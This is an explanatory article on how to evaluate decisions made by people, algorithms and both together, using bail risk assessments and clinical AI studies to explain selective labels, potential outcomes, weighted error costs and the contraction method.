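# Testing whether people and algorithms decide better together: evaluation before and after deployment

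## Three ways of deciding, and outcomes that go unrecorded

In algorithm-assisted decision-making, a judge, doctor or official sees a computed recommendation before making a decision. Much of the research on whether this works concerns bail. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at an arrestee's first court appearance chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before release. The judge may also have a risk assessment. The one researchers tested there, the Public Safety Assessment, uses an arrestee's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula then converts the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail.

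A court could run such a hearing in three ways. In a human-alone decision, the judge never sees the recommendation. In a human-with-algorithm decision, the judge sees it and can follow or override it. In an algorithm-alone decision, the court carries out the recommendation automatically. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compares all three, although the law often requires a person to make the final decision. The algorithm-alone decision is worth including because, even if judges decide better with the tool than without it, their overrides may lead to worse decisions than the tool would make alone.

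### Why an accurate algorithm may not improve decisions

Most studies of these tools have tested whether the recommendations are accurate or biased. Their findings describe decisions made by the algorithm alone. When a judge is involved, the result depends on which recommendations the judge overrides.

In an invented court with 100 hearings, the algorithm's recommendation is right 80 times and the judge overrides it 30 times. Each decision has only two options, so every override either corrects a wrong recommendation or reverses a right one. If the overrides correct all 20 errors and reverse 10 right recommendations, the judge makes 80 + 20 − 10 = 90 right decisions. If they correct only 4 errors and reverse 26 right recommendations, the judge makes 80 + 4 − 26 = 58. The algorithm's accuracy and the override rate are the same in both cases.

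Some judges decide much as they did before risk assessments were introduced. Kentucky and Virginia adopted these tools as part of reforms meant to reduce incarceration of low-risk offenders. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), the tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants, but incarceration rates barely changed. Judges varied a great deal in how closely they followed the tools, so the state averages don't show that every judge ignored them.

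Other judges follow the advice selectively. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to a risk assessment but departed from its recommendations systematically, which suggests they had other aims. Neither public safety nor incarceration rates detectably improved. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), an interview study in four large US criminal courts, describes judges who invoked risk scores in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions, though interviews cannot show how common that is. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards.

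A recommendation can also change decisions without adding any information. Albright, an economist, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which Albright attributes to the recommendations reducing a judge's liability for a release that goes wrong. No measure of predictive accuracy would detect this effect because, as McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*, adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same.

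Some people also follow an algorithm's advice when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they do not show how the same readers would have done with no advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) includes that baseline for another group of clinicians. On cases where the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the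 time alone and 53% of the time with the AI.

Combining a doctor with a strong algorithm may bring little benefit, even when the doctor is willing to use it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several randomised trials of such combinations. In one, doctors with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with it showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

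### Potential outcomes and selective labels

So one has to examine the decisions themselves, and it is hard to tell a good decision from a bad one. Whether cash bail was necessary, for example, depends on what the arrestee would have done without it.

Statisticians handle such questions with potential outcomes. For each case, they define one outcome for each decision the judge could make. With a signature bond coded as 0 and cash bail as 1, Y(0) = 1 means that the arrestee would commit a new crime if the judge granted a signature bond, and Y(0) = 0 means that the arrestee would not. Y(1) is the corresponding outcome under cash bail. Every arrestee has both values, but the court sees only the one for the decision the judge made.

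Ben-Michael and colleagues judge decisions against the baseline potential outcome, Y(0), which is what would happen under the less restrictive decision. Cash bail was unnecessary for an arrestee with Y(0) = 0, and a signature bond was a mistake for an arrestee with Y(0) = 1. How heavily to count each mistake is a separate choice. The Public Safety Assessment predicts behaviour after the less restrictive decision, so Y(0) can be used to evaluate both the judge and the tool.

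The judge's decision also determines whether Y(0) is recorded, because it can be observed only after a signature bond. If an arrestee pays cash bail and goes home, the records show Y(1) instead, since the arrestee now has money at stake. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, where a label is the recorded answer used to check a prediction. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues that also used bail as its example.

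Outcomes are missing for only one of the two kinds of disagreement between a human and an algorithm. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem while advising a small-loans company. When the loan officer had approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, the company knew whether the borrower repaid. When the officer had refused a loan that the algorithm would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

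Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose judges granted signature bonds in 700 of 1,000 past cases, and 120 of those arrestees committed new crimes. An algorithm would have released 650 people. The judges also released 600 of these, 90 of whom offended. The other 50 received cash bail, so nobody knows their Y(0). If none of the 50 would have offended, the algorithm's offending rate is 90 out of 650, or 14%. If all of them would have, it is 140 out of 650, or 22%. The judges' rate was 17%, which lies between the two, so we can't tell from the records whether the algorithm's rate would have been higher or lower.

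Medicine has the same problem wherever a firm diagnosis needs an invasive test, and medical statisticians described it as "verification bias" decades ago. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 visits to a hospital's emergency department, where doctors had to decide whom to test for a heart attack. The definitive test is cardiac catheterisation, in which a cardiologist inserts an instrument into the coronary arteries and injects dye to make blockages visible. Untested patients have no result. Here the active decision, to test, produces the record, so papers on testing may number it 1 and write the outcome of interest as Y(1). It matters which decision reveals the outcome, but the number given to that decision is only a convention.

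*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how misleading the tested patients can be. Its emergency-department data include 2,437 visits that led to catheterisation and 65,854 that led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. The researchers trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to predict which catheterised patients would go on to receive a stent or bypass surgery. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, and guessing gives 0.5. The models' AUROC was 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients and 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients.

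The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because untested patients have no catheterisation result. Schubert and colleagues had to use a different outcome for them, major cardiac events within 30 days. But a figure below 0.5 is bad on any outcome that tracks danger to the heart, because it means the models tended to give lower scores to the patients who went on to have such events.

### What the decision-maker saw and the records omit

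Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to how doctors choose whom to test. Doctors may still catheterise a patient with a normal-looking ECG because of worrying symptoms or a blood test. Catheterised patients with normal-looking ECGs therefore tend to have warning signs that are not among the model's inputs, and the model learns to associate a normal-looking ECG with disease. That association fails in untested patients because most of them lacked those warning signs.

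The symptoms in this example are an unobserved confounder, something that bears on both the decision and the outcome but is missing from the data. Bail hearings have many possible confounders of this kind. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, surveyed bail judges and found that some gave weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, which their algorithm did not consider.

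Unobserved confounders make the selective labels problem harder to solve. If judges used only what is in the file, an analyst could estimate how often arrestees held on cash bail would have offended by looking at released arrestees with the same files. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single answer by making a similar assumption, that outcomes go missing at random among cases with the same recorded characteristics. But if a judge set cash bail for one of two arrestees with identical files after hearing about a threat to a witness, the released arrestee's behavior is no longer a fair guide to what the other would have done.

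Mullainathan and Obermeyer could see the bias in their own data. Their algorithm did not use ECGs, because they had them for only some of the patients. When they added the ECGs for that group, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients, and for every untested patient whom the algorithm had placed at highest risk. Emergency room doctors could look at those ECGs. Filling in the missing test results from the algorithm's predictions would therefore have overstated the danger to untested patients and blamed the doctors for too many missed heart attacks. Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead looked at what happened to high-risk untested patients over the next thirty days.

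### Before or after deployment, from records or by experiment

Evaluations differ in their timing and in the source of their data, two things that are easily confused. An evaluation can come before or after deployment, the point at which people deciding live cases start to receive the recommendations. For data, researchers can use records of decisions made in the usual way, or they can run a randomised experiment, in which chance determines the cases where a person sees the recommendation.

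Many studies use existing records before deployment or experiments after it. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with bail decisions that judges had already made, while Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a randomised trial on live hearings. But experiments can also take place before deployment. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients, each randomly assigned to take place with or without an AI assistant.

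Records can also come from a period when the algorithm was already in use. Angelova and colleagues used data from a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges had long had a risk assessment and frequently overrode it. Defendants were assigned to judges more or less at random, which helps the analysis a good deal, but the study still counts as one based on records because no researcher randomized the recommendations.

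| | Records of ordinary decisions | Randomised experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | Kleinberg and colleagues: an algorithm against judges' past bail decisions | Cusacovich and colleagues: doctors with and without an AI assistant, on simulated patients |
| **After deployment** | Angelova and colleagues: judges overriding a risk assessment already in use | Ben-Michael and colleagues: live bail hearings with and without the recommendation |

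Of the three comparisons, only human-alone against algorithm-alone is possible before anyone has worked with the algorithm. D'Amour explains this in terms of backtesting, which means applying a way of deciding to closed cases. An analyst can run an algorithm on last year's files and get its recommendation for every case, but cannot go back and show those recommendations to last year's judge, so there are no human-with-algorithm decisions to study. The missing values of Y(0) still limit the comparison that is possible. Cusacovich and colleagues got human-with-algorithm decisions before deployment by having doctors use the tool on fictional patients.

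Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, use the same distinction to separate their method from the trial framework of Ben-Michael and colleagues. Guerdan and colleagues describe the trial framework as a way to make comparisons after deployment, when some cases have come with a recommendation and others have not. Their own method is for comparisons before deployment and uses data from the status quo policy, meaning the way people decide now. It takes a proposed rule that depends only on recorded information and calculates a range for how much better or worse the rule would perform than the status quo.

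They add in a footnote that the range tends to become uninformative if the proposed policy also uses unrecorded information. A judge who receives a recommendation still has such information from seeing and hearing everything else in the courtroom. The method can therefore assess an algorithm that would replace the judge, but it reveals little about how the judge would decide with the algorithm's help. With a trial, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues can directly estimate the difference between human-alone and human-with-algorithm decisions, but they can only give upper and lower bounds for algorithm-alone decisions, because nobody carried those out.

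Whether an evaluation comes before or after deployment depends on which way of deciding is meant. Guerdan and colleagues test their method on about 48,000 synthetic records, based on real patient data, from a programme of extra care for high-risk patients. Doctors already had an algorithmic risk score when they chose whom to enrol. The proposal under evaluation was to enrol patients by the algorithm's predictions alone, so the evaluation came before algorithm-alone decisions were deployed but after human-with-algorithm decisions were. Such records allow a comparison of those two ways of deciding, but they contain no human-alone decisions, so they cannot show whether the score had helped the doctors.

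Ben-Michael and colleagues also extend the trial framework to ordinary records, provided that whether a person saw the recommendation was as good as random among cases with the same recorded characteristics. The framework still needs some cases that people decided with the recommendation and some that they decided without it.

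## Choosing the comparison and the measure of a good decision

"Better together" can mean that people decide better with an algorithm than without it, or that the two together decide better than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls the first human augmentation and the second human-AI synergy.

People working with an AI can decide better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time when they could see an AI's predictions. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so letting people override it lowered accuracy by four percentage points. When the same experiment used bird images, people were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%, so the combination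 did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it.

The same split appears when they pool 106 experiments. They measure each difference by Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. People with AI beat people alone (g = 0.64) but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies, and got 0.53 and −0.35. The 0.53 rests on 1,955 comparisons but the −0.35 on only 171, because few of the experiments also measured the AI alone. Results varied so much between experiments that these averages are not good forecasts for a particular court or clinic.

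The right comparison depends on what the organisation could do instead. If the law requires a judge to decide, a court considering a tool mainly needs to know whether the judge does better with it than without it. A hospital that could let software read a scan unaided also needs to know whether a doctor using the software does better than the software alone.

### Counting errors and weighing them

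A hotel review is either fake or real, so accuracy is easy to define. For bail, Ben-Michael and colleagues define accuracy by comparing each decision with the baseline outcome, Y(0). This comparison produces a confusion matrix, a table showing the two kinds of correct decision and the two kinds of error. "Positive" refers to both the strict decision and the bad outcome that would justify it.

| | Signature bond | Cash bail |
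|---|---|---|
| **Y(0) = 0:** would not offend on a signature bond | True negative | False positive |
| **Y(0) = 1:** would offend on a signature bond | False negative | True positive |

The false negative proportion is the number of false negatives divided by the total number of cases, and the false positive proportion is defined likewise. The more familiar false negative and false positive *rates* divide instead by the number of cases with Y(0) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, respectively.

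The two errors do different kinds of harm, so adding them up requires a view of how bad each one is. Ben-Michael and colleagues fix the cost of a false negative at 1 and write the cost of a false positive as a multiple of it, here called l. Right decisions cost nothing. The average cost per case is the classification risk:

R = false negative proportion + l × false positive proportion

When l = 1, the two errors count equally and R is the share of decisions that are wrong. Someone who thinks a new crime is worse than an unnecessary cash bail would choose an l below 1, and someone who thinks the opposite would choose one above 1.

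Take two invented policies, P and Q, applied to the same 1,000 arrestees, 300 of whom would offend on a signature bond.

| Per 1,000 cases | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 140 | 160 |
| False positives | 170 | 120 |
| True positives | 160 | 140 |
| True negatives | 530 | 580 |
| Total given cash bail | 330 | 260 |

P's risk is 0.140 + 0.170l and Q's is 0.160 + 0.120l. At l = 1, Q has the lower risk, 0.280 compared with 0.310 for P. At l = 0.2, P has the lower risk, 0.174 compared with 0.184 for Q. The risks are equal when 0.050l = 0.020, or l = 0.4. P is therefore better only if l is below 0.4, meaning that a false positive is less than two-fifths as bad as a false negative. Switching from Q to P avoids 20 false negatives but adds 50 false positives, or 2.5 for each false negative avoided.

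The value of l can't be found in a dataset, but researchers can report which values favour which way of deciding and leave the choice of l to the people responsible. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this for the Dane County trial, using values from 0.01 to 100. Human-alone decisions were better than algorithm-alone decisions when l was 1.78 or more. For lower values, the data did not show which was better.

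A recommendation implies a value of l. If an arrestee would offend with probability p, a signature bond has an expected loss of p and cash bail has an expected loss of l(1 − p). Cash bail therefore has the lower expected loss when p is above l/(1 + l), which is 50% for l = 1 and 33% for l = 0.5. A tool that recommends cash bail above 33% will look too harsh to an evaluator who sets l at 1, even if its risk estimates are perfect. The problem is then the threshold, which is much easier to change than the risk model.

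### Why average outcomes are not enough

An ordinary A/B test assigns cases at random to two versions of a service and compares the average outcomes. A court could test P against Q this way and count new crimes. If cash bail always prevented crime, there would be 140 crimes per 1,000 arrestees under P and 160 under Q, so the test would favor P. But this count omits the extra 50 people who had to find bail money for no reason. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) describes the A/B test as a special case in which only the outcome matters and the decision itself adds no loss. Here, that means setting l to zero.

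Now suppose cash bail changes nobody's behaviour. There would be 300 crimes under either policy, so the A/B test would show no difference, even though P makes 310 errors and Q makes 280.

Comparing the average decision as well helps, but it can still miss an improvement. Suppose a recommendation leads a judge to move 40 cash bails from people who would not offend to people who would. There are then 40 fewer false positives and 40 fewer false negatives, but the number of cash bails stays the same, and so does the number of crimes if bail has no effect on behaviour. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) make this point about their early results from Dane County in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. On average, giving the judge the Public Safety Assessment had little effect on decisions or on arrestees' behaviour, but they warn that such averages are "not informative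 about whether it helps judges make better decisions". That depends on who gets the strict decisions, and a randomised trial can detect a change in who gets them if researchers analyse decisions and outcomes together, case by case, instead of averaging each separately.

### Strict decisions that prevent nothing

The 40 switched cash bails may not have been a real improvement. The people who now have to pay bail would have offended without it, and in this example they offend with it too. Judged by Y(0), cash bail was the correct decision for them, even though it prevented nothing. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has an important limitation because it uses only one potential outcome, and whether a decision is right may depend on both.

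This concern arises in practice. In the early Dane County data that Imai and colleagues report, 110 of the 481 arrestees given cash bail still committed a new crime. So cash bail failed to prevent crime in some cases where a measure based on Y(0) could count it as correct.

Imai and colleagues take both outcomes into account by sorting arrestees into three groups.

| Group | After release | After the strict decision |
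|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new crime | No new crime |
| Preventable | New crime | No new crime |
| Risky | New crime | New crime |

They then estimate how much the recommendation changes the chance of a strict decision within each group. A helpful recommendation should raise that chance for preventable cases and lower it for safe ones. For risky cases, whether it should rise or fall depends on the burden to society of detaining people who would offend either way. The baseline measure groups preventable and risky cases together, because both have Y(0) = 1.

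Nobody can directly observe which group an arrestee belongs to. The table has no row for people who would offend only after the strict decision, because Imai and colleagues assume there are none, an assumption they call monotonicity. It is plausible if the strict decision means jail, but they note that it could fail for cash bail, if raising the money puts someone under enough financial strain to commit a crime. Under monotonicity, a released arrestee who does not offend must be safe, and one who offends despite the strict decision must be risky. A released arrestee who offends could be preventable or risky, and one who does not offend after the strict decision could be safe or preventable.

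With random assignment and monotonicity, Imai and colleagues can tell whether the recommendation made strict decisions more or less common in each group, but not by how much. To estimate the size of the effect, they also assume unconfoundedness, which means that no unobserved factor influences both the decision and whether the arrestee offends. Suppose that, among arrestees with a certain kind of file, 30% of those released offend and 10% of those given the strict decision offend. If the two sets of people are otherwise alike, 70% of arrestees with such files are safe, 10% are risky and 20% are preventable.

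The Dane County judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and, in some cases, details from the defence about the arrestee's job, family and time in the area. This information could break the second assumption. Imai and colleagues recognise the problem and test how much their results would change if such information mattered. The baseline measure answers a narrower question, but its answer is much better supported because comparing human-alone with human-with-algorithm decisions this way requires neither monotonicity nor unconfounded decisions by the judge. If the strict decision always prevented the bad outcome, there would be no risky cases, and the two approaches would sort people identically.

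### Which measures the data can support

Koch and Imai ask more generally which measures of this kind researchers can estimate. A standard loss depends on the decision and the outcome that followed, while a counterfactual loss can also depend on what would have happened under the decisions not taken. Classification risk is a counterfactual loss because its penalty for imposing cash bail depends on what the arrestee would have done without it.

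Some counterfactual losses cannot be estimated from any trial. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients survive without a drug and 60 of every 100 survive with it. The drug may make no difference to anyone, or it may save 40 patients and kill 40 others. A "do no harm" rule might assign a loss of 2 for each patient killed by the drug and 1 for each patient who dies because they didn't receive it. In the first case, treating everyone and treating no one are equally good. In the second, treating everyone gives a loss of 80 and treating no one gives a loss of 40. A trial would produce the same survival figures in both cases, so it couldn't show whether treating everyone is worse than treating no one under this rule.

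Koch and Imai prove where the boundary lies. If decisions in the data are as good as random among cases with the same recorded characteristics, researchers can estimate the difference in risk between any two policies exactly when the loss is additive. For two options, that means it has the form

loss = a(d, Y(0)) + b(d, Y(1)) + c(Y(0), Y(1))

where d is the decision. The first two terms each use a single potential outcome. The third can use both, but it does not depend on the decision, so it cancels when one policy is compared with another. Classification risk qualifies because it uses only Y(0). The "do no harm" rule does not, because its charge depends on the decision and both outcomes at once. Monotonicity removes the obstacle for outcomes with two values: if the drug can never kill anyone, every counterfactual loss becomes additive.

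They also show that, with only two options, any additive counterfactual loss ranks policies in the same order as some standard loss. For classification risk, the equivalent standard loss adds 1 for each release followed by a crime, subtracts l for each release without one, and assigns 0 to everyone given cash bail. An A/B test would therefore rank P and Q correctly if it averaged this loss instead of crime. With three options, an equivalent standard loss may not exist. For example, a judge who can release, supervise or detain might want to count detention as worse when supervision would have been enough, and no standard loss can express that.

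Some statisticians doubt that counterfactual losses make sense. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, respond to an example by Gelman and Mikhaeil in which minimizing such a loss means choosing a game of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death over one with a one-in-seven chance. They apply the same numbers to a bail decision, where one in six arrestees would be rearrested after release and one in seven after cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, cash bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of arrestees and causes one for 12%. Someone who minds harm caused by the state more than harm it fails to prevent could reasonably choose release. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences are consistent, provided they rank whole sets of potential outcomes and not just the outcomes that occur. The proof does not make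 the loss usable, because the 14% and 12% depend on assuming independence, which no trial can check. Under monotonicity, the assumption that cash bail never causes a rearrest, the 12% would be zero.

### Measuring the wrong outcome

All these measures depend on the records containing the outcome people care about. Courts care about crime, but their records usually show rearrest. People chose to use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending in COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes the score as an unbiased measure of rearrest but a biased measure of reoffending.

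Substituting arrest for crime can change the result of a comparison even if the police are even-handed. If half of all would-be offenders would be arrested, regardless of who they are, recorded false negatives fall to 70 for policy P and 80 for policy Q. Half of the true positives are now recorded as false positives, because those people would not be arrested, so false positives rise to 250 for P and 190 for Q. P now appears better only if l is below 0.17, compared with 0.4 when the outcome was crime, so an evaluator who set l at 0.3 would wrongly choose Q.

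Arrests are not evenly spread either. As *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) points out, people in a group with a higher arrest rate are more likely to be rearrested, but not necessarily more likely to reoffend. Some researchers have therefore preferred to use arrests for violent crime, where the police have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) checked this with almost 3.5 million violent incidents reported to police in 16 US states. The chance of arrest varied widely by place and type of offence. Black and White offenders were arrested at similar rates for murder and rape, but White offenders were generally more likely to be arrested for robbery and assault, largely because arrest rates were lower in jurisdictions with larger shares of Black offenders. An evaluator can't correct for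 this with a single factor, and the data also leave out crimes never reported to the police.

A well-documented case of a mismeasured goal comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped a hospital choose patients for an extra-care programme. The algorithm was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted patients' medical costs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than equally ill White patients, partly because they had less access to care. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

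Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new algorithms on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Doctors saw the original score and helped decide whom to enrol, but they did little to offset its bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores, a difference that could be due to chance.

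The choice of outcome also affects how people compare with algorithms. The patients actually enrolled accounted for 2.9% of all costs. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of patients with the highest predicted costs, they would have accounted for 10.0%. The gap in their share of active chronic conditions was much smaller, 3.3% against 4.7%. An evaluator who looked only at cost would have greatly exaggerated the advantage of automatic enrolment. Even the smaller gap does not reflect the doctors' judgement alone, because eligibility rules and other administrative matters also affected who enrolled.

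Such comparisons tend to favour the algorithm because it was built to predict the recorded outcome, while people may have been considering something broader. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) reviews experiments on people deciding with algorithms and finds that only a small fraction examine this kind of mismatch.

### Aims the algorithm does not predict

A recorded outcome can also be accurate but cover only one of several things that matter. By law, the Dane County judge had to consider the risks of a missed court date and a new crime, along with other factors such as ties to the community. If the judge sets cash bail for someone who would miss court but not commit a new crime, the decision is a false positive in a table about crime and a true positive in a table about court appearances. Researchers can repeat the analysis for each recorded outcome, as Ben-Michael and colleagues do. The relevant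 outcomes also depend on local law. New York's statute directs judges to focus on the risk of a missed court date, so a table about new crimes would be a poor test of whether a New York judge had done what the law requires.

Aims that leave no record are harder to handle. Suppose an arrestee has a 40% chance of offending and the evaluator has set l at 0.5. Cash bail is then the better choice, because the risk is above the 33% threshold. But the judge has learned that the arrestee is the only carer for two small children and probably couldn't pay. If that makes an unnecessary cash bail three times as bad as a new crime, the threshold rises to 75% and the judge should grant a signature bond. The judge's risk estimate is the same as the algorithm's, yet an evaluator who uses one value of l for everybody will score the override as the worse choice, with an average loss of 0.4 against 0.3 for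 cash bail.

An override is not justified just because the judge has an aim beyond the outcome the algorithm predicts. Judges who detain more people just before an election also have such an aim. Before the results come in, evaluators need to decide which aims are legitimate and record the facts relevant to them, such as whether an arrestee has dependants. They can then set a separate l for those cases.

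## Comparing an algorithm with past decisions through differences between decision-makers

When a judge detains someone, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released. But another judge in the same court might have released a very similar person. If the court assigns cases to judges at random, researchers can use the lenient judges' records to learn about the kinds of people strict judges detain.

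Courts rarely assign judges by lottery. In New York City, the judge at a bail hearing is whoever is working in the courtroom that day. Kleinberg and colleagues compared hearings in the same courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week, and found that defendants' recorded characteristics were unrelated to the judge's leniency. They therefore treated the assignment as if it were random.

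### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which starts with the people a lenient judge released and uses the algorithm to choose which of them to detain in a simulation. Because contraction never releases anyone that judge detained, the analyst doesn't have to guess any missing outcomes.

Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 cases to each of two judges, and a "failure" is a missed court date or a new crime.

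1. The lenient judge released 900 people, of whom 180 failed.
2. The analyst ranks those 900 people by the algorithm's risk score.
3. The analyst detains the 100 with the highest scores, on paper. The records show that 50 of them failed, so 130 failures remain among 800 released people.
4. The strict judge also released 800 people, of whom 152 failed.

When the algorithm chooses whom else to detain, there are 22 fewer failures than under the strict judge. The analyst can also hold failures constant and compare detentions. Reducing failures from 180 to 152 means preventing 28. If half of the additional people detained would have failed, that takes 56 extra detentions, compared with the strict judge's 100.

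The comparison has to be at equal release rates because a judge can reduce failures by detaining more people. Equal rates also remove the need to choose l, the relative cost of a false positive. If 22 fewer of the 800 released people fail, then 22 more of them are people who would not fail but would have been kept in jail under the strict judge's approach. Both kinds of error fall by 22, so classification risk is lower for any positive l. The comparison does not show whether 800 was the right number to release, which does depend on l.

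The 800 people in step 3 are not necessarily the ones the algorithm would release by itself, because contraction leaves in jail the 100 people the lenient judge had already detained. Suppose the algorithm alone would release 40 of those 100 and instead detain 40 of the 800, including 12 who failed. There would then be 118 known failures, plus an unknown number among the 40 newly released people. The total could be anything from 118 to 158, so the algorithm alone might do better or worse than the strict judge, who had 152 failures.

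Contraction therefore tests the lenient judge's detentions combined with the algorithm's. The result matches what the algorithm would decide alone only if it would also have detained everyone the lenient judge did. The difference matters less if the lenient judge detained very few people. Lenient judges' records are also the most informative about the whole caseload. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves that, among comparable cases, the most lenient decision-maker's records give the highest lower bound on the share of people with the outcome. In the example, the lenient judge's records show that at least 180 in 1,000 people would fail, compared with at least 152 from the strict judge's records.

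### Bail decisions in New York City

Kleinberg and colleagues applied contraction to New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. Their 2017 working paper, an earlier version of the journal article, describes 758,027 defendants who had a bail decision. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants in the main sample, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. New York law required judges to consider only that risk, so the algorithm predicted missed court dates. The paper calls missed court dates "crime" for convenience, so its widely quoted reductions in crime are reductions in missed court dates.

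The algorithm combined many small decision trees and used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. The researchers trained it on released defendants and tested it on about 111,000 cases that were not in the training data. Judges released 48.5% of the riskiest 1% of defendants by the algorithm's ranking, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

That doesn't prove the judges misjudged the risk. They may have considered jail so harmful that they were willing to release someone who would probably miss court. To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers divided judges into five groups by leniency. If judges agree with the algorithm about who is risky and differ only in how much risk they accept, the additional people detained by stricter judges should be the riskiest of those whom more lenient judges would release.

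The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. All of the second group's extra detentions could have come from the 12% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, but only about a third did. The table compares the results of those extra detentions with what the algorithm would have achieved, starting from the most lenient group's releases.

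| Who chooses the extra people to detain | Increase in detention rate | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient group of judges | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| Algorithm, with the same increase in detention | 6.6 points | 20.1% |
| Algorithm, with the same fall in missed court dates | 2.8 points | 9.9% |
| Model of judges' usual decisions | 6.6 points | 13.4% |

The algorithm's advantage was smaller against the stricter groups but did not disappear. On average across all four groups, the algorithm needed 48% as many extra detentions as the judges to achieve the same fall.

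For the last row, the researchers trained a different model to predict whom judges would detain, without using any information about who missed court. Detaining people in the order of these predictions, starting with those judges would be most likely to detain, gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. If judges departed from their usual practice because they had noticed something useful in the courtroom, the model should have done worse than they did. The researchers conclude that these departures were mostly noise. Averaging many judges' opinions could have helped the model, but models of individual judges also did better than the judges' actual decisions.

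Contraction can only add detentions, but a court adopting the algorithm would also want to release some people whom judges now detain. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated this by assuming that detained defendants would miss court at the same rate as released defendants with similar records. If the algorithm released as many people as the judges did, there would be 24.7% fewer missed court dates. If the number of missed court dates stayed the same, the share of defendants in jail would fall from 26.4% to 15.4%, a reduction of 42%.

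These are the study's best-known results, and they depend on a stronger assumption than contraction does, because detained defendants may have looked more dangerous in ways that the records omit. The researchers therefore also tested a very pessimistic assumption, that everyone whom even the most lenient judges would have detained was certain to miss court. The reduction in missed court dates then fell to about 14%, which is 58.3% of its original size, and the reduction in jailing fell to about 19%, which is 44.2% of its original size. The first reduction shrinks less because most of it comes from detaining risky people whom the judges released, and their outcomes are on record.

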